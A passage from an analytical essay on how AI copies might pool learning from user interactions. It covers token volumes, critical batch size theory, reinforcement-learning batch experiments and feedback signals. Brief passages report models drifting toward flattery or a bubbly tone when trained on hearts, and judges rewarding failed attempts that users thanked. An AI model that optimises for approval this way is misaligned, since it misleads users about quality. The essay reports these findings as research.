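| One AI company, Altman's guess, December 2025 | 10 trillion | 14 million | 7.2% |
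| OpenAI's API, early 2026 | 22 trillion | 30 million | 3.3% |
| Google, all products, May 2026 | 107 trillion | 148 million | 0.7% |
| Google's API, third quarter of 2026 | 46 trillion | 64 million | 1.6% |

None of these companies reports what share of its tokens the model writes, but a typical exchange suggests the size. Suppose a user sends ten messages of 100 tokens and gets ten replies of 300. The model processes the whole conversation again before each reply, so it reads 19,000 tokens in all and writes 3,000, or 14% of the total. At that share, even Altman's 10 trillion would contain 1.9 million person-days of written text. Coding agents write a smaller share. An agent that reads 50,000 tokens of a program to produce a 500-token change writes only 1%, and if all of Google's API traffic looked like that, the written text would fall somewhat short of the forecast.

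Large providers have almost certainly reached the volume that Steinhardt expected for 2030. OpenAI's volume had to grow 5.4-fold from the one count that clearly covers written text, and the company had more than two and a half years to do it. Google's API traffic more than quadrupled in one year.

Much of this text may be unavailable for pooling, however, because API customers are mostly businesses, whose data OpenAI leaves out of training by default. The number of ordinary conversations is a better guide to how much could be pooled than the API totals, but the evidence for that number is weaker.

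### What a human-equivalent year measures

The number of years depends on which human activity Steinhardt compares with the model's writing. The rate of 380 words a minute comes from a study of inner speech, which found that people think in flashes of a few words. Expanding those flashes into complete sentences gives about 4,200 words a minute. Steinhardt preferred 380 because it is close to the rates at which people read and listen. Here is what 720 billion tokens a day would amount to at each rate:

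| Human activity | Words a minute | Years a day |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 160 | 6,500 |
| Reading | 300 | 3,500 |
| Thinking, in fragments | 380 | 2,740 |
| Thinking, expanded into full sentences | 4,200 | 250 |

The result also depends on the conversion from words to tokens. Steinhardt used OpenAI's ratio of four tokens to three words, but suspected that two tokens per word might be more accurate, which would cut the number of years by a third. Models are also wordy, so each of their words may contribute less than a person's. On the other hand, they produce code and referenced arguments faster than any human author could.

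A human-equivalent year also includes nights and weekends, so it contains 8,760 hours of thinking, while someone with a full-time job works about 2,000 hours a year. A million 24-hour person-days therefore equal 12,000 working years.

Rose Hadshar used this kind of conversion to make Steinhardt's numbers easier to grasp. Hadshar assumed that people work eight hours a day, five days a week, fifty weeks a year, and looked up rough sizes for various groups. On these assumptions, the world's PhD students do a little over 8,000 human-equivalent years of work in an average day. Employees of the US Department of Defense do close to 2,000, Amazon's about 900, all mathematicians just over 400 and all AI researchers nearly 200. A model that gathered 2,500 years a day would match about a third of the work of the world's PhD students combined, or more than ten times that of all AI researchers.

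Hadshar added that it would do thousands of times the work of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. By Hadshar's own figures, the ratio is closer to 900, since the three companies' daily totals of a year and a half, ten months and four months add up to about 2.7 years.

The same post also discusses Steinhardt's forecast that the copies could do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. Hadshar calculated that about 40 million people would be needed to do that much work in the same time. That is more than the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, and nearly as many people as the German labour force. But Steinhardt's hardware could work that fast only if it had also trained the model in 2.4 months. If training took 1.2 years, as in the estimate of 1.5 million copies, the same work would also take 1.2 years, and 6.6 million people could do it in that time.

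These comparisons make the quantities easier to grasp, but they treat an hour of a model's text as equal to an hour of a person's work or study. By that measure, if the models wrote all of Altman's 10 trillion tokens, one company's copies were doing 38,000 years of thinking a day in 2025, more than four times the total for all PhD students. Few people would say that the models were learning four times as much as the students.

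One reason is that conversations repeat one another. If a hundred thousand people ask how long to boil an egg, the model writes a hundred thousand answers but learns very little after the first few. A few heavy users can also account for an enormous amount of text. *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (Axios, 2026) reports Altman's remark that OpenAI's biggest internal user goes through about 100 billion tokens a month. That is 4,600 person-days of "experience" every day, or nearly 13 years, from one person's work. About 216 such users would use 720 billion tokens a day, including what their models read.

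Some of the volume comes from unnecessary tasks, which Amazon employees admitted to giving AI agents to keep their places on an internal leaderboard, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming a huge issue*. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that monthly token totals mostly reflect computing effort rather than real use or practical value.

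The totals are also inconsistent. According to Tom's Hardware, Altman said that the average person in the world now uses 100,000 tokens a month. For eight billion people, that would be 800 trillion tokens a month, a quarter of what Google alone reports. OpenAI and Google must be counting different things.

A more basic problem is that Steinhardt's unit, the human-equivalent year, measures what the model writes, while the new information comes from the user. When a user pastes in the instructions for a new tax form, the model's reply adds nothing about the form that the user didn't supply. In the ten-message conversation, the user contributed 1,000 tokens, a third as many as the model wrote and less than 5% of what a provider would report as processed.

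Models also learn less from each token than people do. Steinhardt's figures imply that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, or 1,140 human-equivalent years. A twenty-year-old has had at most 20 such years and could still reason more reliably than GPT-3. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-3, which had picked up facts about far more subjects than any twenty-year-old knows, but it does show that people and models learn very different amounts from a year of experience.

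### Why volume still matters

Steinhardt's claim that the model could observe more about people in an hour than anyone does in a lifetime holds up fairly well if we count only the users' words. If users write a third as much as the model, they contribute 240 billion tokens on a day when it writes 720 billion. Someone listening without sleep to speech at 160 words a minute would need about 2,100 years to hear it all, and almost 90 years to hear an hour's share. Transcripts leave out a great deal that people learn from faces and from living with one another, but these would come from more strangers than any person has ever heard from.

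Rare events also become common across a large number of conversations. If a particular question comes up once in ten million messages, a human adviser who answered 50 questions every day would see it about once in 550 years. ChatGPT's copies handle 2.5 billion messages a day, so they would see it about 250 times daily, in different wordings and from people with different circumstances. A doctor may see a rare side effect once in a career, and experts probably err most often on cases they don't get to practise. Pooling can add the most in these rare cases, because retraining on ordinary web text does little for cases that hardly anyone writes up.

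Volume helps with new events for the same reason. On the day the tax office changes its form, books and web pages may not yet explain the new version well, but thousands of users could be trying to fill it in. Some will later report that the office rejected their return.

At 720 billion tokens, a single day's output would be 2.4 times as long as everything OpenAI trained GPT-3 on. If a company discarded 99.9% of it as repetitive or useless, 1,000 person-days would remain. Even if the model needed 57 times as much text as a person to learn the same amount, it would still gain about 17 days of human learning every day. If its copies wrote 10 trillion tokens a day, it would gain about 240 days under the same assumptions.

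Both discounts are guesses, and a company might find far fewer than one token in a thousand worth learning from. The calculation also assumes that the model can absorb a thousand person-days of text in one day's updates as well as it would if the text arrived gradually.

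## How large can a batch grow before more copies stop helping?

Larger batches eventually stop helping, though Steinhardt's forecast treats batch size as a minor obstacle to learning from a million copies. While batches are small, doubling the batch size roughly halves the number of updates the model needs to reach a given level of skill. Once batches are very large, doubling them barely reduces that number, because the average gradient is already accurate and the model can still move only a short way at each update. The shift happens around what researchers call the critical batch size. If a company's copies supply more data than that, the model can still learn from all of it, but only by making more updates one after another.

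### Why a more accurate gradient stops helping

Let G be the gradient averaged over all the text that the model might process. The gradient from a single text equals G plus a random error. Averaging the gradients from B independent texts divides the variance of that error by B, so its typical size falls by a factor of √B. The typical error for a batch of 10,000 texts is therefore a tenth of that for a batch of 100.

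The gradient noise scale compares the error with the gradient itself:

B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here tr(Σ) is the variance of the gradient between texts, summed over all the weights, and |G|² is the sum of the squared entries of G. In a batch of B_noise texts, the error in the average gradient is about as large as G. OpenAI describes the noise scale as a measure of how much the data vary from the model's point of view. If a thousand users paste in the instructions for the new tax form, their gradients are mostly similar, so the noise scale is small and the last 900 conversations add little to the first hundred. Gradients from a thousand conversations on unrelated subjects are much less similar, so averaging all of them helps more.

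McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) used this quantity in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* to work out how much a larger batch can help. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and its error is ½w². If w is 10, the error is 50 and the true gradient is 10. If the gradients from individual examples scatter around 10 with a standard deviation of 100, the noise scale is 100² / 10² = 100 examples.

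An exact gradient could remove all 50 units of error in one update, by moving the weight straight to 0. With a noisy gradient, a step of that length would usually land far from 0, so the best step is shorter. The best step size works out at 1 / (1 + 100/B), and the error that one update removes on average is 50 / (1 + 100/B):

| Examples in the batch | Best step size | Error removed by one update | Error removed per example |
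|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 45 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 49.5 | 0.005 |

Going from 1 example to 10 makes the update nine times as useful. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 makes it 9% more useful.

The same calculation works for a model with many weights. Let H be the matrix of curvatures, which records how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. An update with step size ε changes the error by about

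−ε|G|² + ½ε² × (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the loss from the slope changing along the way (GᵀHG) and from noise pushing the weights in useless directions (tr(HΣ)/B). A larger batch shrinks only the noise part. With the best choice of ε, an update gives a fraction 1 / (1 + B_noise/B) of the improvement an exact gradient would, where B_noise is now tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG. If the curvature is the same in every direction, H cancels and B_noise reduces to the simpler formula.

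With one weight, a single exact update is enough to reach the best value. Real models need many updates even with exact gradients, because the error is much steeper along some weights than others. Suppose one weight has a curvature of 100 and another a curvature of 1. Any step size above 0.02 makes the steep weight overshoot by more each time. At a step size of 0.01, the shallow weight closes only 1% of the remaining distance to its best value at each update, so it takes about 230 updates to go 90% of the way, however much data each update uses.

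Let K_min be the number of updates that the model would need with exact gradients. With batches of size B, the number of updates K and the total amount of data N are then

K = K_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

N = N_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

The two formulas are equivalent because N is B times K and N_min is the critical batch size, B_crit, times K_min. In this theory, B_crit equals the noise scale.

| Batch size | Updates needed | Data needed |
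|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × B_crit | 11 × K_min | 1.1 × N_min |
| 1 × B_crit | 2 × K_min | 2 × N_min |
| 10 × B_crit | 1.1 × K_min | 11 × N_min |
| 100 × B_crit | 1.01 × K_min | 101 × N_min |

Training at the critical batch size, B_crit, takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum data. Raising the batch size from 10 times B_crit to 100 times B_crit saves 8% of the updates but uses nine times as much data. The Kempner Institute's *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* defines the critical size in practical terms, as the size beyond which a larger batch can shorten training only by using more computation.

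Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, tested a closely related formula in reinforcement learning. They measured how closely the average gradient of a batch points in the true direction, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment. The formula is

alignment = c / √(1 + B_noise/B)

If c is 1, the alignment is 0.30 when the batch is a tenth of the noise scale, 0.71 when it equals the noise scale and 0.95 when it is ten times the noise scale. The formula was tested on a simulated running robot, with the true gradient estimated from about two million attempts. The formula's predictions for smaller batches had a median error of 0.003.

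The factor c matters for pooling because it does not depend on batch size. In the experiments, c was lower when training relied on a second network's imperfect predictions of how an attempt would turn out. Users who tend to reward flattering answers could introduce the same kind of bias, and averaging feedback from a million copies would not remove it.

### Measurements in pretraining

The theory assumes plain gradient descent and equal curvature in every direction, and neither holds for language models. Developers train them with Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight separately. In *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) found that Adam has a much larger critical batch size than gradient descent with momentum. The example with a steep and a shallow weight suggests why. If the optimizer can take longer steps for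 the shallow weight, the model needs fewer updates, and each update can use more data.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, therefore measured the critical size directly. They used the versions of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, with one billion and seven billion weights. They started several short runs of 2 billion tokens from checkpoints saved at different stages of training, varying the batch size and adjusting the step size to match. They defined the critical size as the largest batch whose final loss was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch.

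The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, probably because almost any text pushes an untrained model in the same direction. It then rose quickly and levelled off around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 16.8 million tokens. For the smaller model, it appeared to reach half that level after 168 billion tokens of training and the full level after 503 billion. The larger model followed a similar curve.

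The noise scale was several orders of magnitude below the measured value for both models, and for the larger one it didn't rise and fall with that value. A company that used it to plan pooling would conclude that a few copies were enough, when its model could learn efficiently from thousands.

Merrill and colleagues then tested the measurement by training the one-billion-weight model on 608 billion tokens in three ways. One run used batches of 1,024 documents throughout, one used 4,096 throughout, and one started at 1,024 and doubled the batch twice as the critical size grew. After a final stage with a falling step size, these were the results:

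| Batch size in documents | Final loss | Updates saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.549 | none |
| 4,096 | 2.551 | 75% |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 2.543 | 43% |

Quadrupling the batch barely changed the loss, even though 4,096 documents exceeded the measured critical size for most of the run. On a separate question-answering measure, the run with the smallest batches did slightly better than the other two.

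Their plateau marks the largest batch with no noticeable penalty, whereas B_crit in the formulas is the batch size at which the data requirement has doubled, so B_crit could be larger. In the 2-billion-token test, a run with 4,096-document batches also had only about 120 updates to recover from the change of batch size. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that longer tests might produce higher estimates and that they chose the 0.01 tolerance arbitrarily.

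The critical batch size depends much more on the amount of training data than on the size of the model. Earlier studies cited by Merrill and colleagues found that the critical size, averaged over a whole training run, grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data. A run with 100 times as much text could then use batches about ten times as large. Merrill and colleagues could not tell whether their own curve, which flattens out, would produce that pattern.

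In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a case where the 2018 formulas fail. They trained models of up to one billion weights with a constant step size, using batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. At first the smaller batches needed less data to reach a given loss, as the formulas predict, but later the larger batches needed less.

With a constant step size, the noise never dies away. In the one-weight example, with a step size of 0.1, the error settles at about 26 with batches of 10 examples and at about 2.6 with batches of 100. Getting the error below 10 takes batches of more than 26 examples, however long training lasts. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that each target loss had a minimum batch size and a most efficient one, and that both rose as the target loss fell. When they raised the batch size in stages from 2 million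 to 6 million tokens, the training loss stayed lower than in a run with the batch size fixed at 4 million.

Developers normally shrink the step size toward the end of training, which removes most of this noise. A model that learned from its users indefinitely would never reach that final stage, so it might benefit from larger batches than a conventional training run would.

### How far to move at each update

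A larger batch reduces the number of updates needed only if each update moves the weights farther. Under plain gradient descent with small batches, the best step size grows in proportion to the batch size, as the one-weight table shows. Under Adam, it grows more slowly. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so the length of the step hardly changes when averaging makes the gradient smaller and less noisy. But the share of each step that goes in the right direction grows with the square root of the batch size, as long as the gradient is mostly noise.

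If a developer quadruples the batch, the same data provide a quarter as many updates, but each update moves the weights twice as far in the right direction. With the step size unchanged, the weights travel half as far in that direction overall (¼ × 2). Doubling the step size restores the full distance. In general, the square-root rule multiplies the step size by √k when the batch becomes k times as large.

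The square-root rule is a good starting point for choosing the step size. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that, for a 208-million-weight model trained with a different optimizer, the best step size grew as the batch size to the power 0.56, compared with 0.5 under the rule. With the step size tuned for each batch, the final loss differed by at most 0.004 between batches of 256,000 and 2 million tokens. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) needed a small correction to the rule in their own tuning. They also point out that a developer who knows the critical batch size does not thereby know which step size to use with it.

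### Batches of scored answers

In reinforcement learning, the model often gets a single reward for an entire response, so researchers count the batch in responses. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model on 4,853 mathematics problems. They used GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training favours the ones that score above the group's average. Each batch supplied one update, and the step size followed the square-root rule. They recorded how much data and time the model took to reach about 77% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition:

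| Responses per update | Updates | Responses used | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 102,000 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 4,096 | 30 | 123,000 | 8.8 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |

For batches of 512 to 8,192 responses, the learning curves stayed close together when plotted against the total number of responses. With batches of 16,384, the model needed 60% more responses than with batches of 8,192. These numbers are approximate because the team tested the model only at intervals, but the difference between the two sizes is large, and the gradients changed as the theory predicts. Up to 8,192 responses, the average gradient shrank almost as fast as pure noise would. In the largest batches it shrank more slowly, a sign that averaging had already removed much of the noise.

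The step size mattered. When the team doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 responses without raising the step size, the model needed 67% more responses and the run took 16.9 hours instead of 11.9. A company that connected more copies to its trainer and changed nothing else could make its model learn more slowly.

The limit also varied with the task and the method. With a different model and PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, Li, Wang and colleagues found that learning was similar for batches of 256 to 2,048 responses but differed at 4,096. With GRPO, learning depended on the total number of responses, at least over the narrow range they tested. The model learned about as much from eight answers to each of 128 problems as from sixteen answers to each of 64.

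Longer tasks can benefit from larger batches. Wei and colleagues measured the noise scale for simulated robots that received one reward at the end of each attempt. For the running robot, it rose from 144 attempts to 4,032 when the task grew from 5 actions to 200. For a simpler pendulum task, it rose from 13 to 533. It is harder to tell which actions earned the reward in a longer task, so it takes more attempts to average out the effects of chance. An AI agent that works for hours and gets a single judgment from its user might therefore benefit from a very large number of copies. Cursor, which trains its coding model on its users' interactions, has said that its training objective needs large batches.

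A large noise scale is not an advantage in itself, since it means the model learns less from each attempt. Better feedback can reduce the number of copies needed. Wei and colleagues trained agents to do command-line tasks, some of them with a critic, a second network that estimates partway through a task how well the agent is doing. Batches of 128 attempts with a critic worked as well as batches of 512 without one, and used about a quarter of the computation.

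### Several updates from one collection of responses

Generating responses usually takes most of the time in reinforcement learning, so developers tend to collect a large set, split it into smaller batches and make an update from each. By the second update, the model differs from the version that wrote the responses, so the data are no longer fully on-policy.

Li, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Two Clocks*, studied this arrangement with a 1.5-billion-weight mathematics model. They collected between 512 and 8,192 responses at a time and made eight updates from each collection. Although they used the square-root rule, larger collections made the model learn more slowly per response, and the penalty grew with the step size:

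| Step size used with 512 responses | Extra responses needed with collections of 4,096 | Estimated critical size of a collection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 40% | 9,300 responses |
| 0.000005 | 72% | 4,000 responses |
| 0.00001 | 134% | 1,900 responses |

The middle column shows how many responses the model needed to reach 15% accuracy. The critical sizes come from a fit over several accuracy levels. Each update used an eighth of a collection, so at the largest step size the critical batch for a single update was about 240 responses.

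Under the square-root rule, the weights move the same distance in the right direction per response as the batch grows. But that movement can produce less progress when the steps are long enough to overshoot. In the one-weight example, with no noise, one step of size 1.5 takes the weight from 10 to −5 and removes 75% of the error. Two steps of size 0.75 take it to 2.5 and then to about 0.6, which removes over 99%. With a higher starting step size, this overshooting begins at a smaller batch size.

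The noise scale was again a poor estimate of the critical batch size, this time because it was too high. At almost every checkpoint it was above 60,000 responses, many times larger than any of the critical sizes. Part of the gap comes from the choice of step size. McCandlish and colleagues' theory assumes that the developer finds the best step size for each batch size, while Li, Quan and colleagues set it by the square-root rule. Tuning it separately might have recovered some of the lost efficiency.

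Outdated responses caused only part of the penalty. Even with one update per collection, the model needed 20% to 45% more responses with collections of 4,096 than with collections of 512. This conflicts with the Tencent results of Li, Wang and colleagues, who saw no clear loss up to 8,192. Their model was 20 times as large and they compared accuracy to within about one percentage point, so both findings may be right for their own settings. The penalty was much larger for a general-purpose model of 1.5 billion weights, which needed 86,000 responses to reach 8% accuracy with collections of 4,096 and 14,000 with collections of 512.

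Larger batches did not delay training collapse either. GRPO normally ignores parts of a response once the model's probability of writing them has changed too much, a safeguard called clipping. When Li, Quan and colleagues removed it, training collapsed after roughly 30,000 to 50,000 responses in both cases they compared closely. The collapse came after 648 updates with collections of 512, but after only 56 to 80 with collections of 4,096. With clipping, training lasted about twice as long for the small collections and four times as long for the large ones. A company that moved to larger batches would therefore overestimate how long training would stay stable if it counted updates.

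### What a million conversations could do

Steinhardt observed that developers train with batches in the millions, and those batches are counted in tokens. The fixed batch in Zhou and colleagues' comparison contained 4 million tokens, or 4,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. A million copies that each have one such conversation supply a billion tokens, about 60 times the OLMo plateau.

About 17,000 of those conversations would fill a plateau-sized batch. If we treat that size as B_crit, an update from 17,000 conversations makes 50% of the progress of an update from an exact gradient. Adding the other 983,000 raises this to 98%, so the copies that supplied them contribute slightly less to that update than the first 17,000 copies.

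The company gets much more from the same text by dividing it into smaller batches and making the updates in succession. The formula gives these results, if the critical size stays constant throughout:

| Updates made from a billion tokens | Tokens per update | Total progress, in exact-gradient updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 0.98 |
| 6 | 167 million | 5.5 |
| 60 | 16.7 million | 30 |
| 600 | 1.67 million | 55 |

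Sixty updates achieve about 30 times as much as a single giant averaged update. Using 600 doesn't quite double that, because the data are then the main limit.

Applying the OLMo figure to a frontier model is only illustrative. Nobody has published such a measurement for a trillion-weight model that learns from conversations, and its critical size could be much larger or smaller. If the square-root pattern holds and the model has trained on 100 times as much text as OLMo had at the plateau, its critical size would be 168 million tokens. A billion tokens would then be six times the limit for one efficient update, instead of 60 times.

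At 500 tokens a minute each, a million copies would write 8.3 million tokens a second, enough to fill a plateau-sized batch every 2 seconds. Training on a full day's text at that batch size would take about 43,000 updates, one after another. Merrill and colleagues' large-batch run made fewer updates than that in its entire training on 608 billion tokens.

Adding processors can shorten an update only up to a point, because the data must pass forward through the model's layers, and the gradient back, one layer at a time. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* calls this limit the "latency wall". If an update took 10 seconds, the company could still process all the text by making each batch five times as large, but by the formula it would make only a third as much progress from the same text.

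Averaging the copies' gradients produces one update per exchange, however many copies take part. A central trainer that receives their text can instead divide it into batches of whatever size works best. Data centres can get a similar benefit by taking several local steps between averages, as in DiLoCo.

The copies don't need new weights after each of those updates, and delivery is too slow for that anyway. If a company tests each version before release, a learning cycle takes far longer still. This delay does little harm when the model is learning to predict text that people wrote, because the text doesn't depend on which version of the model received it.

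Delay is a bigger problem when the model learns from rewards for its own responses. In an hour, a million copies write enough text for about 1,800 plateau-sized batches, all from the same version of the model. Li, Quan and colleagues made at most 16 updates from one collection of responses. Making hundreds of updates would take the model far from the version that wrote the responses, and using all the responses in a single update would waste most of them. In the Tencent experiment, a million copies could have written eight times as many responses as the model needed to reach its target at the efficient batch sizes. But even with the largest batches, the model took six updates, each from newly written responses.

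Running many copies remains useful for learning lessons that rarely come up. Suppose one conversation in a million contains a certain kind of mistake, and other conversations don't affect the weights that would correct it. The noise scale for those weights is about a million conversations, because most smaller batches contain no example of the mistake. A batch of 17,000 would miss it 98% of the time. Common skills may gain little from more than a few thousand copies at a time, but a company could run a million copies and still have only one example of a rare problem to learn from.

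## How much can be learned from each interaction, and how soon?

A user who pastes in the instructions for the new tax form gives the model thousands of words to learn from, while a click on the thumbs-down button gives it only a single rating. The company has the instructions immediately, but a mistake on the form may go unnoticed until the tax office rejects it weeks later.

### Signals in a conversation

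The user's words are the most plentiful signal, since every conversation contains some. A company can train the model to predict them, just as it trains on web pages. The model could learn how people phrase what they want and pick up facts from pasted documents. It would also pick up users' errors, and it would learn little about which of its replies were good.

Training on the replies as well is riskier. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, on conversations in which older OpenAI models had written the replies. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model, fell from 37.9% to 18.9% because it had learned to imitate worse models.

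Ratings are much rarer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about 0.1% of its replies. Hearts are most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often come at the end, so they probably reflect warmth more than accuracy. Written praise is rare too. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model classified only 1.25% of the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, as expressing praise or satisfaction. Some of that praise is for the wrong thing. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that some users were thanking the model for not refusing.

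People also show what they think of a reply by what they do with it, such as keeping or deleting a suggested line of code, or sending a drafted email with or without edits. In WildChat, 4.77% of messages repeated the last request, which suggests that the reply had failed. Software can record such choices without interrupting anyone, so a coding tool can collect a lot of them. They are reliable only if the user can judge the result. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated customer service in which the customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed their request. A program interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it chose for the agent to learn from were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

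Corrections are common. Jin and colleagues classified 26.5% of WildChat messages as refining a request, clarifying it or commenting on the reply. Among messages after a user's fifth, the share was 83%. A correction can show what was wrong and how to fix it, but it can be hard to recognise. When Liu and colleagues compared labels from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with their own hand labels for 109 conversations, the model had found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

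Agents that write code or operate a computer get feedback from the machine after almost every action. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides this feedback into scores and corrections. A passing test gives a score but no information about how to do better. An error message that identifies the faulty line gives both a score and a correction. Test results don't depend on anyone's mood or politeness, though a program can pass its tests and still not do what the user wanted.

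### Experiments with real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues found a way to turn a user's next message into a separate signal for every token of the reply. They show the model the conversation together with that message and ask how likely it would now be to write each token of its original reply. The signal for a token is

A = ln(probability with the user's next message / probability without it)

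Suppose the model began an email with "Hey", which it had given a probability of 0.2, and the user then asked for a formal tone. Given that request, the probability of "Hey" drops to 0.02. A is ln(0.1), or −2.3, so training makes "Hey" less likely. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing. The model's understanding of the user's reply limits how well the method works.

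They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, on 14,000 conversations containing about 50,000 user replies. In one run the conversations came from a filtered set, about 3% of WildChat, chosen for signs of feedback. In another they were a random sample:

| Test | Before training | After filtered conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
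| Following precise instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding requests | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but they came from real conversations, without ratings or human labels. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes another way to train without scores. The model first learns to write answers that would receive a given comment, and is then trained to write answers that would receive praise.

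Jin and colleagues used corrections more directly. They had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite replies that users had complained about, then trained it to favour the rewrites over the originals. The conversations came from 1,268 users. The model's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 20.9% to 35.2%, only half a point above the 34.7% it reached when it rewrote the replies without seeing the complaints. The complaints helped more on other WildChat users' requests, where the model beat ChatGPT's original answers 52.0% of the time if it had seen the complaints when rewriting and 46.3% if it had not.

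Their second method used a reward model, a network trained to score answers, to choose among 64 candidate answers to each request. This raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 77.9%. A version that ignored everything known about the user reached 77.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from the reward model rather than the users' feedback.

Two other results are relevant to pooling. With equal amounts of data, conversations from all 1,268 users produced a better model than conversations from ten. When Jin and colleagues stopped filtering out poor rewrites, the first method's gain fell from about 20 points to about 3.

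Liu and colleagues got mixed results from 20,000 conversations. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the replies that WildChat users had complained about, and the smaller Vicuna-7B trained on the rewrites. Vicuna's score on a set of short questions rose from 6.09 to 6.86 when GPT-4o-mini used the complaints in its rewrites, and to 6.38 when it didn't. On longer and harder questions, using the complaints lowered Vicuna's score from 26.0 to 23.4, while ignoring them raised it to 28.0. One possible reason is that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes pays less attention to precise instructions.

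Han and colleagues tested their method on live users. They trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart, then used it alongside other rewards to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The version trained with a modest weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and the version with a larger weight received 28% more. The most visible change was a bubblier tone, and the model's scores for helpfulness and safety fell. A company can change how a model behaves with a signal this rare, but the extra hearts are weak evidence that the model became more skilled.

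All of these experiments trained on one body of feedback. With repeated updates, mistakes can compound, because each updated model produces the data for the next update. In Kongsilp's simulations, a small model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the judge mistook polite thanks for success, three of five runs collapsed. For two weeks, a stricter judge, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, kept four of five runs close to the results of training on true outcomes. But it accepted few attempts, and by day 60 the model trained on them did no better than one that judged its own work. Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among the accepted attempts had a correlation of −0.81 with final performance. Pooling accepted attempts across copies would help with the shortage, but it would not correct a judge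 that makes the same mistake with every user.

### How much information is in a reward?

A reward that reports only pass or fail carries at most one bit, the amount of information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. It carries less if the result was predictable. For a task that the model completes with probability p, the average information in bits is

H(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

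At p = 1%, a success carries log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, but it happens only once in a hundred attempts. The other 99 failures carry 0.014 bits each. The average is 0.01 × 6.6 + 0.99 × 0.014, or about 0.08 bits:

| Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Attempts per bit | Successes in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 500,000 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 680 | 100 |

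The last row shows both the value of many copies and its limit. One copy would need 10,000 attempts on average to succeed once, while a million copies making one attempt each would succeed about 100 times. But identifying a successful attempt adds only log₂(10,000), or about 13 bits, however long the attempt is, because the model could already succeed once in 10,000 tries.

The formula gives the same result for 99% as for 1%, so a model that already does most of its work well gets little information from each additional success. If 0.1% of replies receive hearts, the hearts carry at most 0.011 bits per reply, or about 11,000 bits per million replies.

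Wrong verdicts reduce the information further. If a task succeeds half the time, each verdict carries 0.53 bits when 10% of verdicts are wrong at random, and 0.12 bits when 30% are. A company can make up for random errors by collecting more verdicts.

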